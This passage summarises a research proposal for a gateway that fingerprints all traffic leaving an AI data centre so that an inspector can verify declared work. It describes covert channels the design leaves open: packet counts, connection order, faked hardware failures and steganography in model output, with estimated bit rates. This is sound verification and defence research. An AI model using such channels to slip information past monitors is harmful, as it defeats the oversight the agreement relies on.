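Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would remove these choices from outside. They designed it for agreements under which an inspector has to confirm that an AI data centre did only the work its operator declared. The gateway would sit on every link between the centre and the outside world and handle outgoing traffic in four steps:

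1. Each side's device commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. Neither side can steer the result.
2. A component called a warden overwrites port and sequence numbers with these random values and sets all padding to zero. Fixed values would be simpler, but predictable sequence numbers would let attackers hijack connections.
3. The warden holds the packets and releases them on a fixed schedule.
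4. Another processor hashes the contents and sends the inspector only the hashes.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive splitters in the optical fibres give each side a copy of the light. Both can check that the warden used the agreed random numbers. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else reached the inspector. The operator also controls the timing of the hashes, so the hashing processor can't use it to signal to the inspector. The inspector can check that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

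Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Holding packets back isn't enough by itself. With a 10-millisecond schedule on a fast link, the operator could still hide about 19 bits in the number of packets in each interval, and potentially much more in their order. Cankaya and colleagues therefore fix both the number of packets per connection and the order of the connections. They estimate what would remain for a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors:

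| Remaining channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing connections | No figure, but much less than before | None specified |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for suspicious failure rates, or add fake failures |
| Choice of words in the model's output | Up to 40 million bits a second | Make the model's output exactly repeatable |

An enclave filter and this gateway complement each other. The filter keeps the model's text inside, which removes by far the largest leak in the table, and the gateway cleans up the packet headers and timing that the filter can't control. The gateway also doesn't depend on Intel's or AMD's attestation. If the parties had it reject everything except a 68-byte record and a unique signature, even a compromised enclave could send only a few bits through it at a time. They would have to add that check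 themselves, because the proposed gateway forwards contents unchanged and leaves any dispute until later, when a leaked benchmark can't be made secret again.

The proposal assumes that the gateway is the only way out, so somebody has to watch the building for hidden radios, signals on the power lines and changes in heat. The operator has to store everything the gateway hashes for as long as the agreement requires, and the inspector needs a reliable way to repeat the computations. The design doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre. Hashing also does little to hide short messages, since an inspector could identify a score by hashing all 501 possible records. That is harmless if the inspector is entitled to the score, but not if an outsider does this.

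Cankaya and colleagues think that blocking every leaked bit is probably futile and aim to prevent larger leaks. They have not yet tested the full design. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, compared with 100 billion on a typical data-centre link, though they cite existing wardens that run at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.
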